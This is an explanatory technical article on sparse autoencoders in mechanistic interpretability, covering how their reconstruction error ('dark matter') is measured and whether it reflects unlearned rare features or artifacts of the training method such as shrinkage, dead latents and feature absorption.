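# What sparse autoencoders leave unexplained in neural networks

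## Sparse dictionaries and what they leave unexplained

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one. It approximates each state as a sum of a few learned directions, and people can often say what a direction stands for. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found directions for the Golden Gate Bridge and for security flaws in code inside Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's commercial language model. SAEs are one of the main tools of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a trained network computes by analyzing its internals. But the sum never exactly equals the original state. Researchers often call the difference dark matter, and they disagree about what it is.

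### Activations, features and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds a vector of numbers for each token, called the activation. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer takes a running total from the layers before it, computes something from it and adds the result back in. This running total is called the residual stream, and researchers often train SAEs on it. For each token, it is 768 numbers long in the small model GPT-2 and 8,192 in Llama-3.1-70B.

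The individual numbers are hard to interpret one at a time, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features instead. A feature is a property of the input that the network itself represents, whether or not any tool has found it. That a text is in French, or that it mentions a dog, are two examples from *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026). The working hypothesis is that every feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and that an activation x is the sum of the directions of whatever features are present:

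x = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + a_d w_d

Here w₁ is the direction of the first feature and a₁ is its strength on this token (zero when the feature is absent).

Superposition occurs when d, the number of features, exceeds n, the number of dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, so some feature directions must overlap, and a readout along one of them also picks up a little of the others. This interference does limited damage as long as few features are present at once. In the smallest case, two features share a single number, which the first pushes up and the second pushes down. A value of +3 probably means that the first feature is present at strength 3, and a value of −2 that the second is present at strength 2. The reading is wrong only when both features occur together. A nonlinear rule that keeps the positive part for one feature and the negative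 part for the other therefore recovers both almost perfectly as they become rarer. Shi and colleagues explain that every linear readout, by contrast, leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

The hypothesis also contains two easily confused claims, which Chris Olah separated in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). The first is that a feature is a single direction, and the second is that features combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. Olah considered the second much deeper and thought most interpretability work could survive even if the first were false. An SAE depends on both claims and on sparsity, which means that any one token involves only a small share of all the features. If all of this holds, it should be possible to recover the feature directions from a large set of unlabeled activations.

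### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x into a long list of strengths f, and the decoder turns the list back into an approximate activation x̂:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The SAE learns the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the vectors b_enc and b_dec in training. The function σ sets most of the strengths to zero. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the activation space, and the decoder multiplies each column by its strength, adds up the results, and adds the fixed offset b_dec. The set of columns is called the dictionary, and it has many more columns than the activation has dimensions. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had from about 1 million to about 34 million columns.

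Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025), the technical paper for a set of open dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models, uses this word to distinguish what the SAE has learned from the features the network is supposed to contain. Much of the older literature uses "feature" for both, which is unfortunate because whether the latents match the features is disputed.

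Training adjusts the matrices to make two quantities small at once. In the original form of the method the loss is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M)

where M is the number of latents. The first term is the squared length of the difference between the activation and its reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, charges for every unit of strength, and the constant λ sets the price. Without it the SAE could use thousands of latents on every token and the description would not be short. Templeton and colleagues multiply each strength in the penalty by the length of the matching decoder column. Otherwise training could lower the penalty for nothing, by halving a strength and doubling its column, which leaves the reconstruction exactly as it was.

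The L1 penalty grows with how strongly latents fire, although its purpose is only to limit how many do. Two later designs separate these matters. A TopK SAE computes all the strengths, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent during training. Strengths above the threshold pass through unchanged, and those below it become zero. Its loss replaces the L1 penalty with λ times the number of active latents. Suppose four latents have raw strengths of 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. TopK with k = 2 keeps the first two, while JumpReLU with every threshold at 0.3 keeps the first three. On another token, the same thresholds might keep one latent or ten. JumpReLU differs from TopK in that it can use more latents on some tokens than on others, as He, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable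 Features with Sparse Autoencoders*. It is also harder to train, because the number of active latents changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so training has to use an approximate one.

The L0 of an SAE is the average number of active latents per token. For a TopK SAE, it is k or slightly less. The Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries have target L0 values between 10 and 150.

### The reconstruction error

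The reconstruction error is the activation minus the reconstruction, e = x − x̂. It is a vector with as many entries as the activation. In a network whose activations have three entries, the activation on some token might be (3, 4, 1) and the SAE's reconstruction (3, 3.8, 0). The error is then (0, 0.2, 1). The squared length of the activation is 9 + 16 + 1 = 26 and that of the error is 0.04 + 1 = 1.04, so the error has 1.04/26 = 4% of the activation's squared length.

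By one measure, the SAE has missed 4% of this activation. It reconstructed the second number as slightly too small and left out the third entirely. If the later layers of the network mostly use the third number, the SAE has lost nearly everything that mattered on this token, but if they don't use it, the loss is trivial. The error is 4% in both cases, so researchers measure the shortfall in more than one way.

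### Three ways to measure the shortfall

The commonest measure is the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU. It divides the average squared length of the error by the average squared distance of the activations from their own mean x̄:

FVU = mean of ‖x − x̂‖² / mean of ‖x − x̄‖²

A perfect SAE has an FVU of 0, and always returning the mean activation would give an FVU of 1. Papers often report the variance explained instead, which is 1 minus the FVU, so 90% explained is an FVU of 10%. Subtracting the mean can change the result considerably. If activations in the three-number network averaged (0, 0, 0), the token above would contribute an error of 1.04 against a variation of 26, or 4%. If they averaged (3, 3, 0), the token would differ from the mean by only (0, 1, 1), which has a squared length of 2, and the same error would be 52%.

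McDougall and colleagues warn that FVU measures only the error in the activation itself, not how that error affects later layers, and they pair it with a second measure, the loss increase. To calculate it, researchers run the model on ordinary text, replace the activation at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, and compare the model's prediction loss, its average error in predicting the next token, with that of the intact model. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that this replacement raised GPT-2's loss from 3.96 to 4.04 nats per token (a nat is the natural-logarithm unit of loss). A rise of 0.08 nats means that the probability the model gives to the correct next token falls by about 8% on (geometric) average.

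Some papers convert the loss increase into a percentage, the loss recovered. They replace the activation with zeros or with its mean, which raises the loss, and measure how much of that rise the reconstruction avoids. Shi and colleagues point out that the two replacements give scores on different scales, and that a model may predict so badly with zeros that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison.

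The third measure comes from circuit analysis, which traces how a model arrives at one particular output. Researchers usually do this with transcoders, which are sparse dictionaries trained to reproduce a layer's computation rather than its activations, as an SAE does. The circuit diagram for a prompt has a node for every active latent and an arrow wherever one latent influences another. Because the transcoder's output is always somewhat off, the diagram also needs error nodes, which carry the difference so that the diagram still matches the network. The diagram doesn't explain what these error nodes contain. The measure is the share of influence, along all paths from the input tokens to the output, that passes through at least one error node.

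### Typical values

The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet are the usual historical reference. Templeton and colleagues trained three, each with fewer than 300 latents active on an average token, and each explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. In 2024, up to 35% of the variance was therefore unexplained in a model already in commercial use.

More recent figures often look far better, though some of the difference comes from the way the measure behaves. Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs with k = 64 on the middle layers of a range of open models, and in the nine for which they report FVU it lay between 0.04% and 6.7%. They traced these low values to massive activations, which are extremely large values that occur in a few dimensions at a few token positions. Because of them, a single direction can hold most of the variance; in these nine models its share ran from 69%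 to 99.9%. The SAEs reconstruct that direction almost perfectly. In Qwen-2.5-7B the other directions together hold only 0.112% of the variance, the SAE misses 33% of what they hold, and 33% of 0.112% is the reported 0.04%. Without the dominant direction, the FVU of the nine models lies between 11% and 33%. Six of them, with the loss increase alongside, give an idea of the spread:

| Model | FVU, all directions | FVU without the dominant direction | Loss increase (nats per token) |
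|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.44% | 14.1% | 0.081 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.28% | 28.4% | 0.238 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.83% | 25.5% | 0.089 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.04% | 33.0% | 0.115 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.67% | 20.8% | 0.089 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.67% | 21.7% | 0.080 |

An FVU of 11% to 33% is reasonable for 64 numbers. Principal component analysis, the standard way to compress vectors into a few fixed directions, leaves 34% to 74% of the same variance unexplained when it also uses 64 numbers.

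The size of this distortion varies widely among published dictionaries. Delisle and Tan found that the FVU outside the dominant direction is about 2.1 times the total FVU in Gemma Scope 2, while the two are nearly equal in the older Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's dictionaries for GPT-2. For Qwen Scope the typical ratio is 99, but at the layers they checked it drops to about 1.03 after excluding the roughly 0.8% of activations with extreme lengths. An FVU is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which tokens it includes and whether the activations were rescaled first. It also depends on L0. In GPT-2, the FVU outside the dominant direction was 18% with 32 active latents, 15% with 64 and 11% with 128.

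Smaller studies fall in a similar range. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that SAEs explained 80% to 90% of the variance in nearly every component studied. It also reports about the same fraction for the small model Pythia-70m and for an untrained copy of it, so a low FVU does not by itself show that the dictionary has found anything the network learned. Outside language, *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) reports that SAEs with 32 active latents explained 85% of the variance in the early layers of Geneformer, a model of gene activity in single cells, and 77% in the last layer.

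The dictionaries in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) explain 92% to 96% of the variance, but with an L0 of 252 to 727 for activations that have only 320 dimensions. In two of the three layers, more latents are active than there are dimensions. Since 320 independent directions with free coefficients can express any such activation exactly, a low FVU in those layers is not much of an achievement, and the description may no longer be sparse.

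Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, trained TopK SAEs on 30 text and image models and report residuals from about 0.11 to 0.50, which shrink as k grows. These residuals should not be read as FVU. Bangachev and colleagues treat them as small enough to support the assumption that representations are sparse, while others consider errors of a fifth or a third a serious gap. For SAEs on language models with a few dozen active latents per token, an FVU between a tenth and a third seems a fair working figure once the dominant direction is removed.

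### Why the percentages do not convert into one another

FVU is an unreliable measure of how much of the model remains unexplained. In the table, Pythia-6.9B has a much lower total FVU than Gemma-2-9B (1.3% against 6.7%), but the reconstruction raises its loss three times as much. FVU and loss increase still rank the models differently when the dominant direction is left out. Qwen-2.5-7B then has the highest FVU of the six, but only about half the loss increase of Pythia-6.9B. When He and colleagues compared SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen3 models, going from an L0 of 80 to 160 hardly changed the variance explained but generally improved the loss. The protein dictionaries leave 4% to 8% of the variance unexplained, yet recover between 99.3% and 100% of the loss.

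The general reason, according to Shi and colleagues, is that the percentages have different denominators. FVU is a share of squared distance, so it weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, regardless of how the network uses that direction. Loss recovered is a share of the increase in loss caused by deliberately damaging the network. The circuit measure is a share of weighted paths, and a path counts as unexplained if it touches even one error node. If a tenth of the influence runs through error nodes at every step, the share that avoids them is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% for two-step paths and 59% for five-step paths. The unexplained share rises from 19% to 41%, although the dictionary is no worse at any step. Shi and colleagues cite a circuit-tracing report by Ameisen and colleagues (2025) in which 39% of path influence ran through error nodes. That figure neither contradicts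 an FVU of 15% nor confirms one of 35%.

The same name has also been used for the share of prompts on which researchers learned something satisfying from the circuit diagram they made. Researchers at Anthropic put this share at about a quarter, by their own judgment. This does not mean that three quarters of the model is unexplained.

### Two meanings of "dark matter"

The term "dark matter" has changed meaning since Olah introduced it in Anthropic's July 2024 updates. He used it for features so rare that dictionary learning may never extract them. He pointed out that Claude had information about small San Francisco coffee shops, while the dictionary had features for only some of the city's neighbourhoods. He was using the term in its early astronomical sense of matter that nobody can observe directly but whose effects are visible. In this sense, dark matter is measured by the number of features.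 He thought the great majority of features might be dark matter, though they would be less important because they are rare.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark, in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), applied the term to the whole reconstruction error, which they divided into a part that a linear map of the activation can predict and a part that it cannot. This is now the usual meaning, and Shi and colleagues adopt it. The two senses can differ greatly in what they cover. A feature that occurs once in a hundred million tokens adds next to nothing to an average over tokens, so a dictionary could in principle have an FVU close to zero and still lack most of the network's features. Conversely, a large error need not contain any rare features. Usage still varies somewhat. McDougall and colleagues, in their list of open problems, use the phrase for "truly non-linear features", which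 is a guess about what the error contains.

There are five main views of what the error contains, and more than one can be right, because the error is a vector and can be the sum of several different parts. It may consist of ordinary features that the dictionary has not learned yet and that a larger or better-trained dictionary would pick up. The method itself may produce the error, because the sparsity rule and the training process distort the reconstruction even of features that the dictionary has found. The error could also come from features of other shapes, such as circles, curves and surfaces, which a list of single directions can only approximate. It could be noise, meaning variation in the activations that represents nothing. Or it could be a part of the network's real computation that has no short description people would understand.

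## The view that the error is features not yet learned

The simplest explanation of the reconstruction error is that the dictionary is too short. If an activation is the sum of the directions of all the features present, and the dictionary reconstructs the features it has learned perfectly, then the error is the sum of the others:

e = sum of aᵢwᵢ over every feature i that the dictionary lacks

On this view, the error consists of the same kind of features that the dictionary already contains. On a token about a particular coffee shop, the SAE's reconstruction might include features for "coffee" and "San Francisco", and the error would be the direction for the shop itself.

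The main argument for expecting many missing features is Olah's San Francisco example in Anthropic's July 2024 updates. Claude had learned about the city's coffee shops and street intersections, but its dictionary had no latents more specific than neighborhoods. The dictionary had 13 million latents, and Olah supposed that each neighborhood has at least a hundred businesses, streets and parks. The model should then have at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary has latents, or more than a billion, each correspondingly rarer in the training text. He made a similar argument about people: Claude had learned who he was, but the dictionary was nowhere near having a latent for him. He also suspected that the model has features for particular things it has memorized, and that these could be very numerous and almost never active.

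The weak step in this argument is inferring a model's features from its knowledge. As Templeton and colleagues point out, a latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state would together specify New York City. If the model represents a coffee shop by combining features in this way, a dictionary that contains those features can already reconstruct it, and no feature is missing. Olah's factor of a hundred is therefore a guess based on what the model knows, made without counting directions.

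### How rare features could add up to a large error

Rare features contribute little to the variance individually, but there may be enough of them to matter. Suppose that a network has a billion features, that the nth commonest occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/n, and that a dictionary has learned the ten million commonest. It lacks 99% of the features. If all features are equally strong when they occur, each adds to the variance roughly in proportion to its frequency. The sum of 1/n up to some large N is about ln N + 0.58, which is 16.7 for ten million and 21.3 for a billion, so

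missing share of the variance = (21.3 − 16.7) / 21.3 ≈ 22%

This is in the middle of the range that researchers typically find once they exclude the dominant direction.

The calculation also assumes that features occur independently, so that their variances add, and that the 1/n law holds all the way to the billionth feature. The result is very sensitive to the exponent. If frequencies fall slightly faster, as 1/n^1.1, the missing share is only 8%, and if they fall slightly more slowly, as 1/n^0.9, it is 42%. Nobody can check the exponent directly for features that no dictionary has found. The calculation therefore shows only that missing features could account for an error of the observed size.

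### Frequency decides which concepts get a latent

If dictionaries miss features because those features are rare, a concept's frequency should predict whether it has a latent. To test this on Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues gave the model a prompt that named a concept and took the five latents most active on the last token. The model wrote an explanation of each latent, and a human rater judged whether any singled out the concept. The model could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

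They then compared chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category, and counted how often each name occurred in text like the SAEs' training data. Larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts. A dictionary was more likely than not to include a concept if the concept's frequency was above a cutoff slightly below 1/N, where N is the dictionary's number of live latents (those that fired at least once in a sample of ten million tokens). The cutoff was similar in all four categories. The largest dictionary had 34 million latents but only about 12 million live ones, so its cutoff was slightly below one occurrence in 12 million tokens. By extrapolation, a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to be likely to include a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

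A 1/n law would produce this pattern if dictionaries learned features in order of frequency and the nth most common feature occurred on about one token in n. Templeton and colleagues suggest this connection only as speculation. They also note as a confound that the SAEs' training text closely resembled the model's own. A rare concept might lack a latent because the SAE saw too few examples, or because the model never formed a feature for it. In the second case, the missing latent would not contribute to the error.

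### Training a dictionary on one domain

Specialized dictionaries help separate these possibilities because they change the SAE's training text but not the model. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) started with a general SAE of 16,384 latents for Google's small Gemma-2b model. They used about 9,200 tokens from physics papers to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of related text from a general web corpus, and trained the SAE further on the retrieved text. They trained a control SAE further on the general corpus instead. They then counted a token in a test set of physics papers as covered if it was among the ten tokens that some latent promotes most strongly in the model's output. At an L0 of 100, the physics SAE covered considerably more of the rare tokens than the control, and many of these were physics terms. Promoting a word is only a rough sign of representing the concept,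 but the two SAEs had the same number of latents and were trained on the same model, so the features seem to have been in the model already.

The added latents can also be useful. In a test with professional biographies, Muhamed and colleagues used specialized SAEs to find and remove gender information from a classifier meant to predict only the profession. They report a 12.5% gain in accuracy for the group on which the classifier did worst.

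O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs only on medical text, about 50 million tokens of questions and answers. These SAEs explained about 15% to 20% more of the variance at layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models than the general Gemma Scope dictionaries did, across all values of L0. They had latents for infectious mononucleosis and the hair cells of the inner ear, while the examples from a general dictionary included latents for the word "often" and the articles "a" and "an".

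Any dictionary fitted to narrow, uniformly formatted text would probably improve in this way, so the remaining error is more interesting. It was smaller, and a linear map of the activation predicted less of it. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that the general dictionaries had failed to learn many linear features that the medical ones picked up. But a nonlinear error remained even though they trained dictionaries of up to about a million latents on a single domain, which is some evidence against the view that missing features explain all of the error.

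### Transplanting latents between dictionaries

A more direct test is to add a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and see whether the error shrinks. Bussmann and Leask did this with eight SAEs, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, for the same layer of GPT-2. They compared latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They called a latent novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was at most 0.7. About 35% of the latents in the larger dictionaries were novel.

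In the smallest pair of dictionaries, with 768 and 1,536 latents, 657 of the larger dictionary's latents (43%) were novel. Bussmann and Leask added the larger dictionary's latents to the smaller one, one at a time, and 628 of the novel latents reduced its error, compared with 281 of the other 879. The smaller dictionary already covered most of what those other latents represent, so adding them counted it twice. One of the novel latents responds to "make sure". The most similar latent in the smaller dictionary, with a similarity of only 0.35, responds to words like "suggest" and "note". When the "make sure" latent is active, the smaller dictionary's squared error is 0.59 higher than when it is inactive, while the larger dictionary's is 0.29 higher.

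Adding all 657 novel latents together cut the smaller dictionary's error by almost 10%. The 1,536-latent dictionary has an error 18% lower (2.22 against 2.72), so the transplanted latents achieved about half of this improvement without retraining. The comparison slightly favors them, because adding them also increases the number of latents active on each token, which tends to reduce the error anyway. Bussmann and Leask call the threshold of 0.7 somewhat arbitrary. Still, the novel latents would be unlikely to reduce the error so consistently if they added no information. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) concludes that part of the error of small dictionaries is information they lack altogether.

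### The objection from splitting

About 65% of the latents in the larger dictionaries were not novel, however, and this is the basis of an objection. Wider dictionaries also divide up what smaller ones already represent. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found one "San Francisco" latent in the dictionary of 1 million latents, two in that of 4 million and eleven in that of 34 million. (In the same region, the two larger dictionaries also had latents about earthquakes, with no counterpart in the smallest.)

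Leask and colleagues found that wide dictionaries also combine known features. A network might have three features for colors and three for shapes. A small SAE can learn these six and use two of them for a blue square. A larger one can learn all nine combinations and use only one for the same square, which satisfies the sparsity rule better but adds no information. To look for such combinations, they trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. It broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people and German. If many latents are like this, some of Olah's missing features could be new combinations of old ones, and a dictionary could keep growing without getting closer to a complete list. But the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance of the directions, so the combinations it found do not fully account for the GPT-2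 dictionary.

Splitting makes the size of a dictionary a poor guide to how many of the network's features it has learned. It does not explain why novel latents reduce the error, and it may also be temporary. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that dictionaries of increasing size learn the network's features roughly in order of frequency and keep the ones they have. They call this the recovery principle. Let pᵢ be the frequency of feature i, and let T(m) be the combined frequency of all features beyond the m commonest. Assuming that activations really are sparse sums of fixed directions, they prove that a sufficiently well-trained dictionary of m latents recovers every feature for which

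pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

Here C is a constant that does not depend on m or the total number of features. The theorem requires that the dictionary use the right number of active latents and that no feature occur only when another does. A second theorem relaxes the latter condition for hierarchies, in which a child feature such as "dog" never occurs without its parent, "pet".

The theorem's guarantee is weak. If frequencies fall as 1/n², the number of features it covers grows only as the square root of m. In the illustration with a billion features, it covers none, because the combined frequency of all features after the ten millionth is 4.6 times that of the most common feature. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more features than the theorem guarantees, so the experiments matter more than the bound.

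Peng and colleagues trained SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents on two text-embedding models, which represent a whole text as one vector. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of the directions for one model and 69.4% for the other had a match in all five larger SAEs, where a match is a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Frequent latents were clearly more likely to persist in the larger SAEs, except for those from the smallest SAEs. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal components.

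The theory also predicts that a broad latent lost to splitting will return in a still larger dictionary. Peng and colleagues found cases of this among latents for the first letters of words. With 512 latents, one responded to nearly all words beginning with "a". With 2,048, the best candidate for an "a" latent responded to only 24% of words beginning with "ab" and 34% of those beginning with "ap", which had latents of their own. With 131,072, an "a" latent responded to 95% of the "ab" words and 93% of the "ap" words, and the separate latents for "ab" and "ap" remained. The dip in coverage disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active latents as the largest, so an overly strict sparsity limit may have been the main cause of the splitting.

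This is good evidence that dictionaries do not simply break into ever finer pieces, but it is weaker for the rarer features, which are the ones at issue here. At 32,768 latents, only 48.5% and 38.9% of the directions persisted, and in the one model where Peng and colleagues repeated the training with a different random seed, only 54.5% of the directions matched between the two runs. Text embeddings may also differ from the residual stream, and they name the residual stream as the natural next test. Their tests compare dictionaries with one another and with labeled examples, so they do not show what the reconstruction error contains.

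### What the view predicts about larger dictionaries

If the error is only missing features, it should keep shrinking toward zero as dictionaries grow, though possibly very slowly. Under the assumptions of the illustration, making the dictionary ten times larger removes about 11 percentage points of unexplained variance. Templeton and colleagues expect the necessary training data to grow in proportion to the number of features, and they think that finding all the features in every layer of Claude 3 Sonnet would take much more computation than training the model did. Olah left open whether far more efficient methods are possible. Without such methods, the rarest features might remain unlearned even if they are ordinary.

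The error fell steadily as the GPT-2 dictionaries grew, but the improvement slowed markedly. Going from 768 to 1,536 latents reduced the error by 18%, while going from 49,152 to 98,304 reduced it by only 6%. The error could be approaching a floor that no dictionary removes, which the constant term in scaling fits is meant to estimate. However, the slowdown could also reflect how the dictionaries were trained. Leask and colleagues trained all eight on the same 300 million tokens, and L0 stayed between 42 and 44 from 3,072 latents upward. A dictionary that has learned more features should also have more of them active on each token. In the illustration, learning the missing 99% would require about 28% more active latents per token, so even a very large dictionary with a fixed L0 would have to leave some of those features out.

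## The view that the method produces the error

A fixed L0 is a limitation of the SAE, not the network, and the method can also create error in other ways. Even if the activations are sums of simple directions, as the theory assumes, training may give the latents the wrong strengths, leave many unused, or point them in directions that match no feature. If these training failures are the main cause of the error, a better SAE with the same number of latents and the same L0 should have a much smaller error.

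### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty in the original form of the method causes an error that is easy to calculate. Suppose that a single feature is present with strength a, that the dictionary has exactly the right direction for it, and that the SAE gives it the strength f. The loss on this token is

(a − f)² + λf

which is lowest at f = a − λ/2. Training therefore pushes the SAE to make every strength too small by the same amount. With λ = 0.4, a feature of strength 2 comes out as 1.8, and the error is 1% of its squared length. A feature of strength 0.5 comes out as 0.3, an error of 16%, and one with a strength below 0.2 disappears. Researchers call this shrinkage, and Shi and colleagues point out that it affects even directions that the SAE has identified correctly.

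TopK and JumpReLU SAEs do not charge for strength, so they should shrink much less. Engels and colleagues nevertheless found that reconstructions from Gemma Scope, whose dictionaries are of the JumpReLU type, were about 10% shorter than the activations. Some of this is probably not shrinkage at all. When a reconstruction is as close to the activation as the chosen latents allow, the error is perpendicular to it, and by Pythagoras's theorem

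‖x̂‖² = ‖x‖² − ‖e‖²

If the error is perpendicular to the reconstruction, a reconstruction that is 10% shorter than the activation has 81% of the activation's squared length. The error has the other 19%, which is an ordinary figure for an SAE. The reconstruction is short because it is missing part of the activation. If it were a perfect copy scaled down by 10%, the error would have only 0.1² = 1% of the squared length.

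Engels and colleagues worried that shrinkage might also explain one of their own results, that a linear map of the activation predicts part of the error. If the map were only undoing the shrinkage, the predicted error would point in nearly the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity close to 1. The similarity was around 0.5, so only about a quarter of the predicted error's squared length lies along the activation.

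### Dead and wasted latents

A dead latent never fires, so it contributes nothing to any reconstruction, and a dictionary with many dead latents is effectively smaller. About 22 million of the 34 million latents in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary were dead. The resulting error looks the same as the error from a dictionary that is too small, because features are missing in both cases. The remedy is different, though, because a training method that kept all 34 million latents alive might find many more features without a larger dictionary.

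A dictionary can also waste live latents on directions the network does not use. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Braun and colleagues (2024) in which a dictionary assigned 593 latents to a single high-variance direction. After the first token position, replacing the activation's value along that direction did not change the model's behavior. A dictionary trained to preserve the model's output, rather than its activations, used two latents for the same direction.

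### An encoder that picks the wrong latents

The encoder calculates all the strengths at once, with one matrix multiplication followed by a threshold or a ranking. This is fast, but it can go wrong when directions overlap. Suppose a dictionary contains the directions A = (1, 0, 0), B = (0, 1, 0) and C = (0.8, 0, 0.6), and the activation is 3A + B = (3, 1, 0). An encoder that measures how far the activation extends along each direction gets 3 for A, 1 for B and 2.4 for C. C is not part of the activation and scores highly only because it overlaps with A. A TopK SAE with k = 2 would keep A and C, and its reconstruction would be (4.92, 0, 1.44). The squared length of the error is 6.76, compared with 10 for the activation, even though the dictionary contains both A and B.

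A search that picks one latent at a time avoids the mistake. It picks A, subtracts 3A and compares the dictionary with the remainder, (0, 1, 0). C now scores 0 and B scores 1, so the search picks B and the error is zero. A trained encoder does better than the simple one in this example. Its weights are separate from the decoder's directions, so it can learn to cancel some of the overlaps, but not all of them when there are many more latents than dimensions.

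Engels and colleagues tested how much of the error comes from this weakness. They took Gemma Scope dictionaries with an L0 of about 60 for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, kept the decoder directions fixed, and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a step-by-step search like the one above that also readjusts the strengths of the latents it has already picked. On each token, the search could use as many latents as the original encoder had. Total FVU fell by 3 to 5%, but the nonlinear error, the part that a linear map of the activation cannot predict, stayed almost the same. The researchers suspect that the search mainly repairs easy linear errors such as shrinkage.

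For these dictionaries, a poor choice of latents explains little of the error and almost none of its nonlinear part. Gradient pursuit can also miss the best combination, because it never reconsiders a latent it has picked, but the conclusion would change only if a much better search existed. The more serious limitation is that the decoder was trained together with the simple encoder. An SAE trained with a stronger search from the start might learn different directions. Because the experiment holds the dictionary fixed, it cannot detect error that comes from the dictionary itself.

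### An L0 that does not match the data

Researchers usually treat L0 as a free choice between a shorter description and a smaller error. But it also affects which directions the SAE learns. Take two perpendicular features, A and B, each with strength 1 when present. Half of the tokens contain both, a quarter contain only A and a quarter contain only B. A correct dictionary has the directions A and B. A mixed dictionary has A and the direction halfway between A and B. With the best possible nonnegative strengths, their squared errors are:

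| Token contains | Correct, one latent allowed | Mixed, one latent allowed | Correct, two allowed | Mixed, two allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only B | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 |

If the SAE can use only one latent per token, the correct dictionary has four times the error of the mixed one. Training would favor the mixed dictionary, and so would a researcher comparing the two by reconstruction error. If the SAE can use two latents, the correct dictionary has the lower error.

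The same thing happens in a simulation with 50 perpendicular features, about 11 of which are active at a time. SAEs trained with a low L0 reconstruct the data much better than a dictionary set by hand to the true features, but at an L0 of 1 the trained latents bear almost no relation to those features. At an L0 of 11, training recovers all 50. According to Shi and colleagues, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) report that too low an L0 leads to mixtures of correlated features, while too high an L0 allows other, degenerate mixtures.

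Nobody knows how many features are active on a typical token in a language model, so nobody knows whether an L0 of 60 is too low. Even with synthetic data, where the features are known, the best L0 can depend on the test. In an audit of SAE benchmarks that Shi and colleagues describe, Chanin (2026) scored dictionaries on whether their directions matched the known features and on whether their latents fired at the right times. The two scores peaked at different values of L0.

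Board games allow a similar check on trained networks, because the position of the pieces determines properties that a good dictionary should contain. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on models that play chess and Othello. One type of SAE scored higher on loss recovered, but the latents of another type represented as much of the board or more. Dictionaries with 8,192 latents also represented the board better than those with 4,096, though the usual unsupervised measures did not distinguish the two sizes.

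### Absorption

A dictionary can also have the wrong latents but no error. The standard case is absorption, which involves a general feature and a more specific one that never occurs without it. Let P and D be perpendicular vectors of length 1 that represent "pet" and "dog". A token about a cat has the activation P, and a token about a dog has the activation P + D.

The correct dictionary has the columns P and D. It reconstructs both tokens perfectly, using one latent for the cat and two for the dog. If P + D replaces the column D, reconstruction is still perfect and the cat still needs only the first latent, but the dog now needs only the second. The dog's L1 penalty, with each strength multiplied by the length of its column, also falls from 2 to √2 ≈ 1.41. Every sparsity rule that penalizes the number of latents or their strength therefore gives the second dictionary a lower penalty.

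An ordinary encoder can produce these strengths. If p and d are the lengths of the activation along P and D, it needs only

pet latent = max(0, p − d)

dog latent = d

For the cat, p = 1 and d = 0, so the latents have strengths 1 and 0. For the dog, p = 1 and d = 1, so they have strengths 0 and 1. The "pet" latent no longer fires on dogs. Someone who looked at its strongest examples would see cats and hamsters, reasonably label it "pet", and then miss every dog when using it to detect pets.

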